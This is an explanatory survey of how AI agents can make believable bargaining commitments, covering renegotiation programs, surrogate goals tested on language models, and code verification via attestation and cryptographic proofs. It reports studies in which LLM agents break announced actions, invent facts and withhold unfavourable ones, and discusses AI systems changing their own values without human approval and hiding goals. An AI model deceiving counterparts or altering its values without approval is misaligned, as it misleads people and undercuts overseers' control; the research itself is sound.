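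Commitments by one player are harder to find. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that deciding whether one exists is NP-hard even with two players, so no known algorithm is fast in all cases. Checking a proposed commitment may also be difficult, because if Bob could match the old actions to the new ones in several ways, each of them has to be an improvement.

### Games that never take place

A program can also respond to what another program would have done in a game that never takes place. People have explored this idea informally on online forums. Suppose Alice and Bob submit programs before a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, the programs play the Prisoner's Dilemma and cannot read each other. If it lands tails, they can read each other, and each demands a share of a pie of 10. Both get nothing if their demands total more than 10.

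If the game on heads were the only one, both programs would defect. But on tails, Alice's program can work out what Bob's would have done on heads. Suppose Alice's program cooperates on heads, and on tails demands 5 if Bob's would have cooperated and 8 otherwise.

| Bob's program on heads | Bob gets on heads | Most Bob can get on tails | Bob's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 3 | 5 | 4 |
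| Defects | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |

Bob does better by cooperating, even though only one of the games will take place. If his program defects but gives way on tails, then on average the extra 3 Alice gets on tails makes up for the 3 she loses on heads.

This works only if the stakes on tails are high enough. Bob gains 2 by defecting on heads, and Alice can take at most 5 more from him on tails. If the probability of heads is above 5/7, even Alice's threat to demand the whole pie on tails won't deter him.

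Alice also risks getting nothing in either game, which happens if Bob's program defects on heads and refuses to give way on tails. She would be safer if she held collateral, something of Bob's that she can keep if his program fails to cooperate. Her program must also verify that the code it reads on tails is the code that would have run on heads.

Programs could use an imaginary negotiation in a similar way. Each program simulates a negotiation between copies of both programs, and carries out the resulting agreement if the conditions the copies set are met. But if Alice's program and Bob's simulate different negotiations, they may not reach a common agreement unless one can work out which negotiation the other is simulating.

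### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé designed programs that keep their original demands but can replace a bad outcome with a better one. They call these renegotiation programs. Each contains a default program, which its owner might otherwise have submitted, and a table of replacements that leave nobody worse off. Alice's program works as follows:

1. It checks whether Bob's program is also a renegotiation program. If not, it does what her default program would do against his.
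2. If it is, her program works out what outcome the two default programs would reach against each other.
3. It looks up this outcome in both tables. If they give the same replacement, it plays its part in the replacement.
4. If the tables give different replacements, it plays its part in the default outcome.

In one of their examples, two AI assistants schedule a meeting for their principals. The first principal gets a payoff of 3 if they meet in slot 1 and 1 if they meet in any other slot. The second gets 3 for slot 2 and 1 for any other slot. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and each principal gets 0. Each principal may submit a program that insists on his or her preferred slot, mistakenly believing that the other will probably give way. But if both put these programs inside renegotiation programs that replace a mismatch with slot 3, each gets 1.

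In a similar example from DiGiovanni's agenda, two agents negotiate over the values of a powerful successor AI. One demands a 50% share, and the other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. Their renegotiation programs make the same demands, but when these demands clash, both agents attempt a takeover without using the device.

Each player also needs a reason to submit a renegotiation program. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé assume that each player chooses the program with the highest expected payoff given their beliefs about what the other will submit. Those beliefs may be wrong, so the players need not reach an equilibrium. They prove that Alice never expects to lose by turning her program into a renegotiation program, provided she is certain that Bob's program won't punish her for it.

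In particular, if the two programs don't end up renegotiating, Bob's has to treat Alice's just as it would have treated her default program. The assumption is plausible because a program that doesn't renegotiate with Alice's gets the same treatment from it as before, so Bob has no obvious reason to have his program treat hers worse. The proof allows that Alice may gain nothing, as well as lose nothing, so DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé also assume that players who are indifferent choose to renegotiate.

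### A guaranteed minimum

Requiring the tables to match brings back the SPI selection problem, because one principal might replace a mismatch with slot 1 and the other with slot 2. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé therefore designed a second kind of program, which specifies a set of acceptable replacements. If the two sets overlap, a rule known to both players selects an outcome from the overlap that can't be improved for one player without harming the other. Otherwise, the default outcome stands.

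Each set can depend on the other player's program. If Alice's set were fixed and she added a modest outcome to reach agreement with one program, the rule might also select that outcome against another program that would have given her more.

Their main theorem is that, under certain assumptions about beliefs, each player prefers a program that helps guarantee everyone a minimum payoff. This minimum, called the Pareto meet minimum, is the payoff each player gets in the Pareto-optimal outcome they like least. In ordinary Chicken, it is 1 for each driver, the payoff for swerving while the other dares.

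Suppose both drivers would have dared and crashed. Alice's program adds every outcome that gives Bob exactly 1 and Alice at least 1. Bob's program does the same with the roles reversed. The only outcome both programs add gives each driver 1. They can achieve this on average with a shared random draw, in which they crash with probability 1/6 and otherwise both swerve. Each then gets an average of 1 instead of −9, even if they couldn't agree on anything better.

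The argument assumes that if Bob's program responds to Alice's additions at all, it only accepts some of the added outcomes. If she also offered outcomes that gave him more than 1, he might try to get those by no longer accepting the outcomes she likes best. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé show that some beliefs satisfying their assumptions give players no incentive to guarantee more than the minimum.

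The guarantee is useful only if conflict is worse than giving in completely. In the pie game, each player's least favourite efficient split gives them nothing, while a real conflict leaves them with 10, so the theorem doesn't show that Alice and Bob would agree to the simulated conflict that leaves each with 40.

The argument also has a flaw, which Lukas Finnveden pointed out. Alice's program offers the minimum to any program of the same general kind, even one that demands more because of the offer. In *Update for readers*, a note at the top of the longer version of the explanation by Macé and colleagues, a member of the team concedes that the argument is "pretty questionable".

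In Chicken, suppose Bob can either accept 3 for each driver or hold out for an outcome that gives him 5. If failure means a crash, he should hold out only if he is more than 6/7 sure that Alice will accept. If failure instead gives him 1, that threshold falls to 1/2. The offer meant to make conflict less harmful can therefore make him more aggressive. The proposed fix is to make the offer only if it doesn't have this effect on Bob. DiGiovanni wrote in 2026 that the fix appeared straightforward but still needed formal confirmation.

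### Unchanged compared with what?

Alice's demands can be unchanged in more than one sense. DiGiovanni distinguishes two properties that Bob might want her policy to have:

- **Participation independence:** her demands are the same as if Bob had not joined the agreement.
- **Foreknowledge independence:** her demands are the same as if she had known, before setting them, that Bob would not join.

A policy can satisfy participation independence without satisfying foreknowledge independence. Suppose Alice demands 60 whether or not Bob agrees to a simulated conflict, but she chose 60 because she expected him to agree. If she had known that he would refuse, she would have chosen 50.

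The difference can matter a lot to Bob. If he demands 50, Alice's demand of 60 leads to a clash, and he gets 40 if he has joined and 10 if he hasn't, so he has good reason to join. But if simulated conflict had never been an option, Alice would have demanded 50 and he would have got 50. Alice's expectation that Bob will join can therefore leave him worse off, even though participation independence ensures that he doesn't lose by joining.

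Alice's expectation can also cause real conflicts. If Bob can't take part in the agreement, her demand of 60 leaves each of them with 10, when each could have had 50. DiGiovanni sees preventing this as the main attraction of foreknowledge independence, because with it, an agent that adopts a simulated conflict treats non-participants no more aggressively than it otherwise would have.

Alice can prove participation independence by using a single module for demands, because Bob only has to compare what the same program does in two cases. Foreknowledge independence is harder to prove, because it concerns the program Alice would have chosen if she had held different beliefs, which her final code doesn't show. Evidence that she fixed her demands before she expected any agreement would help, but expecting an agreement can affect decisions made long before it. DiGiovanni quotes Oesterheld's concern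 that someone who expects to use a safeguard in 20 years might train AI systems differently in the meantime.

DiGiovanni calls his formal definitions provisional and leaves open whether agents need foreknowledge independence. Renegotiation programs satisfy participation independence if the players choose them independently, because neither player can react to the other's choice and each program makes the same demand whether or not the other renegotiates.

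### Doubts about the assumptions

Real agents may not choose their programs independently. Alice might publish hers first to influence Bob's choice. More speculatively, an advanced AI system might respond both to another agent's commitment and to the beliefs and decision theory that led to it. DiGiovanni says that in unpublished work, the core argument for renegotiation doesn't seem to depend on simultaneous choice, but that this needs a more careful check.

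He also questions the assumption that Bob won't bargain harder against players who renegotiate. If Alice withholds the fallback from anyone who bargains harder for this reason, a Bob who responds to the details of her program has no reason to do it. But Bob might respond only to a coarse fact, such as whether she renegotiates at all, because he fears that a policy sensitive to finer details would be easier to exploit. He might then demand more from everyone who renegotiates, including Alice.

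Another difficulty is that each player must be able to verify exactly how the other's program would have responded to programs that nobody submitted. Otherwise, Alice can't rule out that Bob raised his demands because she offered a safer fallback. DiGiovanni suggests that an agent might avoid having to prove this by adopting a surrogate goal and leaving all its bargaining to the agent with that goal. Others would then only have to verify that its goals had changed.

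## Giving an agent a surrogate goal

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that someone gives an AI agent so that others will threaten that goal instead of something its owner values. In an example from *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless Bob leaves a local market. Bob tells his AI negotiator to care as much about stopping Alice from burning $100 as about stopping her from spending it on the ads. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. If the agent gives in, she still gets the market. If it refuses and she carries out her threat, she still loses $100, but Bob's business is unharmed.

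According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in a 2017 blog post. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagined an agent that wants money but cares even more about staying alive. It adopts a strong aversion to any platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm in diameter, hoping that extortionists will threaten to make one instead of threatening to kill it. Eliezer Yudkowsky independently considered a similar idea, and Oesterheld later developed his idea into the more general theory of safe Pareto improvements.

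### Why neither side loses

Suppose the market is worth 50 to Alice and 50 to Bob, and the ads would cost Bob 300. Alice's payoff comes first.

| | Alice threatens to run ads | Alice threatens to burn money |
|---|---|---|
| **Bob's agent gives in** | 50, −50 | 50, −50 |
| **Bob's agent refuses and Alice carries out the threat** | −100, −300 | −100, 0 |

Suppose the agent gives in to 80% of threats to run ads, perhaps because it sometimes doubts that Alice will go through with them. Her expected gain is 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 100 = 20. If the agent also gives in to 80% of threats to burn money, her expected gain is the same, so she loses nothing by switching. If she does, Bob's expected loss falls from 100 to 40. The surrogate goal doesn't protect the market itself, so his whole gain comes from the 20% of cases where the agent refuses.

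Bob also doesn't have to work out how strong Alice's position is. If he instead offered her a fixed sum to leave him alone, he would have to guess how much she could otherwise have extracted from him.

All this depends on the agent giving in to both threats equally often. In the next table, the agent still gives in to the ad threat 80% of the time, and only the rate at which it gives in to the money-burning threat changes.

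| How often the agent gives in to threats to burn money | Alice expects from threatening to burn money | Alice's better threat | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −10 | Ads | −100 |
| 80% | 20 | Either | −40 if she threatens to burn money |
| 90% | 35 | Burning money | −45 |

If the agent takes the new threat less seriously, Alice goes back to the ads and Bob gains nothing. If it takes the new threat more seriously, Alice switches to it, but Bob loses the market more often.

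Giving in too often can also attract threats that nobody would otherwise make. With these payoffs, Alice gains from a threat only if the agent gives in more than two thirds of the time, so she has no reason to threaten an agent that gives in to 60% of threats to run ads. But if that agent gave in to 70% of threats to burn money, Alice would expect to gain 5 by threatening it, and Bob would expect to lose 35.

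Baumann calls a surrogate goal threatener-neutral if it makes threats neither more nor less attractive to threateners. He warns against surrogate goals that make threats less attractive, because threateners might then punish agents for adopting such goals, and would aim the punishment at what the agents originally valued. An agent that refuses all threats runs the same risk.

Baumann also suggests a bolder version, in which the agent learns to try to avoid something its owner would welcome. Bob's agent might treat a $100 donation to his favourite charity as a very bad outcome, so Bob would benefit if Alice threatened to make the donation and then did so. Baumann considers this version particularly brittle, partly because the agent must not prevent such donations when nobody is threatening it.

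### Getting the threatener to switch

If the agent treats both threats alike, Alice has no reason to choose the harmless one. DiGiovanni describes a solution in which the agent gives surrogate threats a small advantage. The agent is as likely to give in to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible original threat that would cost the threatener α times as much to carry out. If α is just above 1, a threat to burn $99 works as well as a threat to spend $100 on ads, and Alice's expected payoff is 20.2 instead of 20.

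Bob could instead make his agent less willing to give in to threats to run ads. But Alice may not know about the surrogate goal, or may ignore it out of incompetence. The agent would then respond to ordinary threats in a way Bob might not have wanted.

A tiny advantage won't get Alice to choose burning money over the ads if she doubts that the goal is real. Suppose she is 95% sure that the agent gives in to 80% of threats to burn money, and otherwise expects it never to give in. She then expects such a threat to succeed 76% of the time. Threatening to burn $100 is worth only 14 to her, so she prefers the ads, which are worth 20. For burning money to match the ads, a threat to burn only $75 must work equally well, which means an α of 4/3. Because Alice then has less to lose, Bob's agent also becomes a more attractive target. Once she is sure of the goal, threatening to burn $75 is profitable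 whenever the agent gives in more than 60% of the time, instead of 67%.

Bob may also not know what downsides each threat has for Alice. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, models a threatener who has private information about such downsides, which include damage to her reputation and the reactions of third parties. For example, burning money might embarrass Alice in front of her investors, so she might still prefer the ads. A larger discount would persuade more threateners like her to switch to the surrogate threat. But Baumann notes in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* (2018) that the more reliably the discount deflects threats, the more it weakens the target's bargaining position.

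Alice might also threaten both the original goal and the surrogate, because a bigger threat may be more effective. Baumann proposes a surrogate goal without an upper limit, so that a threatener who wants a bigger threat can threaten to make a larger sphere or burn $200. The surrogate must also be separate from the original goal. If an agent that fears death adopts the goal of preventing murder, a single death threat targets both goals.

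Costs can also change over time. Better mining technology might make platinum spheres cheap, which would make threats against Baumann's agent more attractive. Burning money avoids this problem, since burning $100 always costs $100, but it doesn't reproduce every effect of a real threat. A punch can knock someone out and stop them fighting back, and attack ads might leave Bob too poor to retaliate.

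Threats that affect several people are even harder to copy with surrogate goals. If Alice threatens a man's life, his relatives also have a reason to give in. If he and his relatives each adopt a different surrogate goal, a threat against his goal puts pressure only on him, so Alice may prefer to threaten his life. If everyone adopts the same goal, people may face threats that would otherwise have concerned only others. Baumann would like the surrogate goals to overlap exactly as much as the original ones do, but he doesn't know how a large population could coordinate on this.

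### Experiments with language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (April 2026), Oesterheld, Maxime Riché and colleagues tested surrogate goals in language models. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, then filtered and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company tries to sell a restaurant owner an overpriced listing in its directory. Depending on the version, the company threatens to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant or to burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also has a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas.

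Some models hardly ever gave in to any threat, so treating two threats alike would have been trivial for them. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as much as to real ones. The researchers therefore wrote prompts that made the models' responses more varied and discouraged them from giving in to pointless threats. The experiments measure whether a model can carry over a given pattern of concessions, whether or not the pattern is sensible.

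The researchers compared four methods:

- They explained surrogate goals in a single prompt and told the model to adopt one.
- They fine-tuned GPT-3.5, which means training it further on examples. In one version, they took its own responses to ordinary threats and trained it to give the same responses to the matching surrogate threats.
- They split the task into three steps. The model first decided whether a scenario contained a surrogate threat, then rewrote any such threat as an ordinary one, and finally responded to the rewritten scenario.
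- They used the same three steps, but with a version of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

In the three-step methods, each step starts with a fresh context, so the context contains nothing about the surrogate threat when the model responds. Otherwise, the model might give in less often because the surrogate threat can't hurt the user. If the first two steps work perfectly, the model will give in to both kinds of threat equally often. Bob's program could similarly pass every demand through a single module, as in the proofs of unchanged behaviour described above.

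To measure success, the researchers sampled 20 responses per scenario and estimated how often the model gave in to the ordinary threat before the change and to the surrogate threat after it. They squared the difference between these two probabilities and averaged the squares over the scenarios. They also corrected for sampling noise, and this correction can make an estimate slightly negative. An average squared difference of 0.001 corresponds to a typical gap of about 3 percentage points.

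Fine-tuning came closest to making the model treat the two threats alike, the three-step method was a close second, and the single prompt did much worse. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on its own responses worked better than fine-tuning it on responses from the more capable GPT-4. But the experiments don't cleanly compare fine-tuning with the three-step method. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, and with the three-step method that model refused to rewrite so many threats that they had results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

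Small errors can matter. If Bob's agent gave in to 77% of threats to burn money instead of 80%, Alice would expect 15.5 instead of 20. For her to go back to threatening to burn money, a threat to burn about $80 would have to work 77% of the time, as often as the threat to burn $100 did.

### Side effects

An agent that dislikes money being burned might try to prevent it even when nobody is making a threat. For instance, it might waste Bob's resources on a campaign against artists who burn banknotes. The researchers tested for this with 1,216 further scenarios without extortion in which a model could stop money from burning.

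| Method | Approximate change in how often the model acted to save the money |
|---|---|
| Three steps | At most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model |
| Single prompt, with step-by-step reasoning | Slightly over 5 points |
| Fine-tuning | 9 points |
| Single prompt, without such reasoning | More than 10 points |

Fine-tuning and the three-step method left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged, and had little or no effect on scores in tests of general knowledge, mathematics and coding. With the single prompt, Claude 3 Opus scored much lower on some of these tests, apparently because it refused more questions, while GPT-4's scores stayed about the same. The researchers favour the three-step method because it handles threats nearly as well as fine-tuning does and interferes least with other behaviour.

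These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may well make fewer mistakes in detecting and rewriting threats. The scenarios are simpler than most real disputes, because the model can only give in or refuse. If Bob could answer attack ads with positive ads of his own, the equivalent response to burning money would be unclear. The experiments also didn't include a threatener who had to choose a target, so they don't show whether the threatener would switch to the harmless one.

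### Making the goal believable

Alice will threaten to burn money only if she believes that Bob's agent cares about money being burned. If she thinks the surrogate goal is fake, she will threaten to run ads instead. Baumann notes that the result is then no worse than without a surrogate goal, because the agent still cares about its original goal and responds to threats against it.

People usually infer what others value from how they act, for example that someone who regularly avoids danger wants to live. But a good surrogate goal shouldn't change what the agent does when nobody is threatening it, so the agent's ordinary behaviour gives Alice no evidence of the goal. The agent could spend some of Bob's money on the goal to convince her, but that money would be wasted.

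Alice may also judge the agent by what is typical of similar agents. In a fight, people assume that a punch in the face will hurt because it hurts nearly everyone. If a man claims that a light tap on the chest is worse for him, his opponent won't believe him. A surrogate goal may therefore need to be common before threateners take it seriously, and Baumann suggests that this may partly explain why people rarely seem to use surrogate goals.

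Once the agent has the surrogate goal, it has an incentive to hide it, since Alice can't threaten a goal she doesn't know about. Baumann concludes that it is easier to announce the goal before adopting it. He hopes threateners will be able to check an AI system's goals by simulating it, or that developers will build systems whose goals anyone can inspect.

Yudkowsky objects that an agent with a surrogate goal would not want to keep it. Since the agent now really cares about platinum spheres, it has a reason to protect this new goal with another surrogate, or to delete its aversion to the spheres. Baumann replies that the agent could commit not to change its goals again, though he admits it isn't clear how. He adds that an agent that chooses the best overall policy in advance wouldn't need to change its goals, because it could follow a policy of taking threats against the surrogate seriously.

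### Who adopts the goal, and when

A surrogate goal may work only if the agent adopts it before making any other bargaining commitment. Suppose Bob already knows that Alice can only burn her own money when he decides how often his agent should give in. A refusal would not hurt him, so he might tell the agent to refuse 80% of the time. Alice would then expect to lose 70 by threatening to burn money, and would have good reason to go back to threatening to run ads. If the agent adopts the goal before deciding how to respond, it has as much at stake as it would if she threatened to run ads. DiGiovanni thinks this order matters more if Alice also insists on foreknowledge independence.

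Bob may therefore have to act before he knows much about the threats his agent will face. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, June 2026) treats a surrogate goal as one kind of partial commitment that an AI system could make early. The system could leave later bargaining decisions to a successor with a surrogate goal, without yet deciding what the successor will demand.

Developers may not allow an AI system to give itself a surrogate goal. They have good reason to forbid it to change its values without human approval, since unapproved changes could make it dangerous. DiGiovanni worries about a case where a war between AI systems has killed everyone who could give approval. He suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system can't consult any humans, and believes it would add little risk. But the system would then have to judge whether a change counts as a surrogate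 goal and whether humans are out of reach, and it could be wrong about either.

Developers can avoid most of this difficulty by giving the system a surrogate goal themselves before they deploy it. They could also use the three-step method, which changes how the system responds to threats without changing its values.

### A goal in place of a proof

DiGiovanni suggests that a surrogate goal might also replace the proofs about unsubmitted programs that renegotiation requires. If Bob's agent minds money being burned as much as it minds the ads, it has no more reason to be aggressive when Alice threatens one than when she threatens the other.

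DiGiovanni lists this as an open question, and nobody has yet shown that it works. Alice would have to be sure that Bob had left all the bargaining to the agent. If he could overrule it or had already fixed its demands, she could learn little from its goals about how it would bargain. She would also need a reliable way to read a neural network's goals. The three-step method changes only the agent's responses, so she could not verify it by reading the agent's goals. She would have to check that the agent rewrites threats accurately and responds only to the rewritten version, which again means verifying its behaviour.

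## What makes a revealed policy believable

When Alice shows Bob a program that will bargain for her, he may have to be sure of four different things:

- The program exists in the form she showed him.
- It is the program that will make her demands.
- It has the property she claims, such as never demanding more than 60, on every input that matters.
- Nothing will override it, such as a later update, Alice herself or another agent working for her.

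Evidence for one of these often isn't evidence for the others. For example, Alice can put her program's text through a one-way function, like the one in the coin toss by telephone, and publish the result as a fingerprint. She can't later produce a different text with the same fingerprint, but she can still run a different program.

If Bob can see afterwards that Alice broke her word, a penalty may be enough to make her promise believable, and he doesn't need to know how she decides. Otherwise he has to rely on her program.

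| What Alice reveals | What Bob needs if a penalty backs it | What Bob needs if only her program backs it |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed demand | She can't escape the penalty | The program runs, always makes that demand, and nothing overrides it |
| A demand that depends on a coin | The same, plus a fair public draw | The program runs, follows the draw, and nothing overrides it |
| A response to Bob's policy | The same as for a fixed demand, plus a record of Bob's policy | The program runs, gives the stated response to each policy he is considering, and nothing overrides it |
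| Her whole program | The same as for a fixed demand, plus a record of the program's text | The program exists, runs, and nothing overrides it; Bob works out its behaviour himself |
| That she will use Bob's secret only as agreed | A penalty works only if misuse would show | All four |
| That she plays one game as she would have played another | A penalty works for token games, but not for a claim about what she would have done | All four |

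Penalties are hardest to apply to the case in the last row. If Alice demands 60 under a simulated conflict and says she would have demanded 60 under a real one, no court can check her claim, because she never made the second demand.

### What an announcement is worth by itself

Language models often break announcements that nothing enforces. In the ICML paper *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the others, and then chose its real action after hearing all the announcements. Between rounds, the agents saw what everyone had done and rated how far they trusted one another.

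When all five agents used the same model, the share of broken announcements depended heavily on the game.

| Model | A game with few broken announcements | A game with many |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% (Weakest Link) | 96.7% (Diner's Dilemma) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% (Weakest Link) | 61.9% (Volunteer's Dilemma) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% (Tragedy of the Commons) | 98.6% (El Farol Bar) |

In Weakest Link, the lowest effort in the group determines everyone's reward, so an agent gains little by misleading the others. In the Diner's Dilemma, however, the agents split a restaurant bill equally, and each does best by ordering an expensive meal while the others order cheap ones. In the settings where agents broke the most announcements, they had already described the deviation in their private plans more than 90% of the time.

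An announcement can be informative even when the agent breaks it. Llama agents in the Diner's Dilemma usually announced that they would order the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one. They broke 98.4% of their announcements, so anyone who knew this could have predicted their orders almost perfectly by expecting the opposite of what they announced. Despite breaking their announcements, the agents earned 2.99 each on average, compared with 2 in the game's equilibrium.

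Agents understood one another less well in groups that mixed models. Llama tended to act on what others announced, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treated announcements as cheap talk. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents had an average payoff of 0.02, while the Claude agents averaged 2.62. Letting the Llama agent announce last, after hearing the others, lowered its payoff to −0.10. Claude and GPT-5.2 agents soon learned to announce truthfully that they would order the expensive meal. Their trust in one another rose, but their payoffs stayed at 2.

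These rates depend on the experiment's design, and Shi and colleagues warn against using them as estimates for deployed systems. Each agent had to state separately what it would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the experimenters assigned the announcements, and nine models departed from them in 56.6% of scenarios. Most of the models usually didn't mention in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise. A follow-up by the same group, *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, let GPT-5.4 agents talk freely and never mentioned deception or strategy to them. In 61% to 93% of the rounds in which agents planned to deceive, they withheld information and sent no deceptive messages.

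### When Bob can check some of the claims

*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) studies what happens when only some statements can be checked. In its game, MIXTALK, a sender knows 12 or 24 facts about a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car, and a receiver has to estimate them all. Half the facts can be checked, but the receiver can make only two to eight checks, depending on the version. The sender receives a small penalty for each claim and a large one if a check exposes a lie.

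Five models played every combination of roles in tournaments. The best senders tended to be weak receivers. Kimi K2 Thinking did well as a sender in the smaller version by inventing and exaggerating facts, but fell behind Grok 4.1 Fast in the larger one, where receivers caught its invented facts more often.

The researchers then changed the rules for one pair of models, with Grok as the sender and GPT-5-mini as the receiver. Without checks, Grok invented and exaggerated much more. When the receiver automatically learned the truth about every fact Grok mentioned, Grok largely stopped inventing facts but left out unfavourable ones more often. The receiver's estimates were most accurate under full checking and least accurate without any. The result comes from a single pair, but it suggests that Bob should also ask what Alice has left out. Because the sender gives something up to make a claim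 in MIXTALK, silence is a less reliable sign of bad news than it was with the cars whose sellers could prove their value for free.

### Penalties for visible breaches

Contracts, deposits and reputation punish Alice after she breaks her word, so they only work if someone can see that she broke it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld consider this close to necessary for any outside enforcement.

Suppose Alice and Bob play the Prisoner's Dilemma, and each puts a deposit in escrow with a third party, who returns it only if that player cooperates. A player gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator, so any deposit above 2 makes cooperating the better choice whatever the other player does. If the third party notices only one defection in ten, each deposit has to be above 20.

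Escrow fails if Alice can gain more from a breach than she deposited, or if the third party is dishonest. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, warn that monitoring and penalties work badly where payoffs are occasionally enormous. They mention losses of $20 million after people exploited a mismatch between penalty and payoff.

Reputation works like a deposit because an agent that breaks its word loses future deals. Suppose Alice gains 2 by defecting now, but Bob then defects in every later round, and she loses 2 each time. She does at least as well by keeping her word if the chance of another round is always at least 1/2. If the current round has ten times the usual stakes, defecting gains her 20, and the chance of another round has to be at least 10/11, or about 91%.

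Leskelä thinks that a good record at low stakes is weak evidence of what an agent will do at high stakes. Most agents would rather be honest while little is at stake, and an agent that could eliminate its rivals would have fewer future deals to lose. Reputation also requires an identity that an agent can't discard. Sun and colleagues note that software agents are more prone than people to Sybil attacks, in which one party pretends to be many.

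### Delegates and public devices

Alice can also hand the negotiation to a simpler agent whose instructions Bob can read. Leskelä gives the example of a manager whose only task is to keep a company in its market, regardless of profit. A competitor who knows this expects the manager to resist where the owners might give way.

Even if Alice can prove what instructions she gave her delegate, Bob can't be sure it will follow them. A language model may misunderstand its prompt or ignore it. In the experiments on surrogate goals, simply telling a model to adopt one worked much worse than the other methods. Bob can more easily check a short piece of ordinary code that blocks any demand except 60, whatever the model proposes. Leskelä also suggests training a delegate for a single negotiation while the other side watches, though carrying out the resulting deal may still require a more capable agent.

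Very simple devices are the easiest to verify, but they can't handle complicated agreements or unexpected events. Unusual weather, for instance, has contributed to nuclear weapons nearly being launched by mistake. So that she can't overrule her delegate, Alice also has to give it powers she can't take back, such as sole control of the account that will pay for the deal.

Sun and colleagues propose decentralised commitment devices, which don't require Alice and Bob to trust a single third party. The main example is a smart contract, a program that a network of independent computers stores and runs. Anyone can read its code and see its results. If the contract has no provision for updates, no single party can change it. Bob can therefore be fairly sure that the contract exists, that it will run, and that Alice can't override its control over her deposit.

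However, the operators who order messages to the contract may see those messages before they take effect. An operator can simulate a message's result and insert its own message just before or after it. Similarly, an auctioneer who has seen all the bids can add a fake one to make the winner pay more. If Alice and Bob send their demands openly, an operator could show Alice's to Bob while he can still change his. They can prevent this by first sending only fingerprints of their demands and revealing the demands later.

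Smart contracts also depend on the information they receive. A contract can pay out a deposit when it receives a report that Alice has sent an army, but it can't check whether she did. Sun and colleagues add that an attacker might disrupt the network so that some commitments never arrive. They call for tests of how well AI agents coordinate under these conditions.

### Hardware that attests which code ran

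Some processors can vouch for the software they run. A typical procedure works as follows:

1. Bob inspects Alice's program and records its fingerprint.
2. Alice loads the program into a protected area of the processor, which computes the fingerprint of what she loaded.
3. Bob sends a fresh random number, so that Alice can't reuse an old answer.
4. The processor signs the fingerprint and the number with a secret key that traces back to its manufacturer.
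5. Bob checks the signature and compares the fingerprints.

This is evidence that the program exists and is running on that processor, but it doesn't show that the program has any particular property or that Alice will act on its output. Bob also has to trust the manufacturer and trust that the key is secret.

This trust is harder to justify in bargaining than in many other uses, because Alice may own the machine that is supposed to hold her to her word. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Nvidia's declared protection for its H100 processor does not cover sophisticated physical attacks or denial of service. Alice could therefore physically tamper with the machine, or switch it off if the negotiation is going badly for her.

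Researchers have broken such protection. In 2018, an attack called Foreshadow exploited a design flaw to extract attestation keys from Intel processors without physical access. In 2025, an attack called TEE.fail extracted keys from newer Intel processors using a cheap device that reads the traffic between processor and memory. Anyone with such a key can sign a fingerprint for a program that isn't running. Manufacturers can revoke a stolen key only after they learn of the theft.

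### Proofs that a model produced an output

A cryptographic proof can replace trust in the hardware. Alice publishes a fingerprint of her model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. When the model produces a demand, she attaches a proof that the fingerprinted weights produced that demand from a given input. Bob can check the proof without having the weights. A proof that also reveals nothing about the weights is called a zero-knowledge proof.

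These proofs were extremely slow until recently. *DiFR* (2025) cites one system that needed about 44 minutes per token, the unit of text that a language model produces. The other figures below are from 2026. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports measurements of an older system, zkLLM. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports proofs of randomly chosen parts of a computation. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a new system and describes FlashProve, which Anthropic developed around the same time.

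| System | Model | Reported cost of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| System cited in 2025 | LLaMA-2, 7 billion parameters | About 2,646 seconds per token |
| zkLLM | A 7-billion-parameter model | 33.6 seconds for 1,024 tokens, 341 times as long as running the model |
| Sampled proof | Llama-2, 70 billion parameters | 1,259 seconds for 5 of 163 parts |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens; across its tests, 41 to 50 times as long as running the model |
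| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters | One second for about 111 tokens |

The comparison is rough because the systems prove different things on different machines. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388.3 seconds for zkLLM on a model of the same size. Llama 4 Maverick also uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for each token. In 2025, *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* applied its method to the larger DeepSeek-V3, but its version for ordinary processors required heavy computation.

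Solberg puts the cost of Sable's 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents, which is negligible in a negotiation over anything valuable. But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and enough of them would leak the weights, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public. By Solberg's account, FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each proof checks only one token. It also accepts a reply that Alice has cut short, and it doesn't check random choices, so if her program demands 50 or 70 at random, she could rerun it until it demands 70. Sable prevents such cheating by proving every token, where the reply ends, and that the program used a random seed Alice didn't choose.

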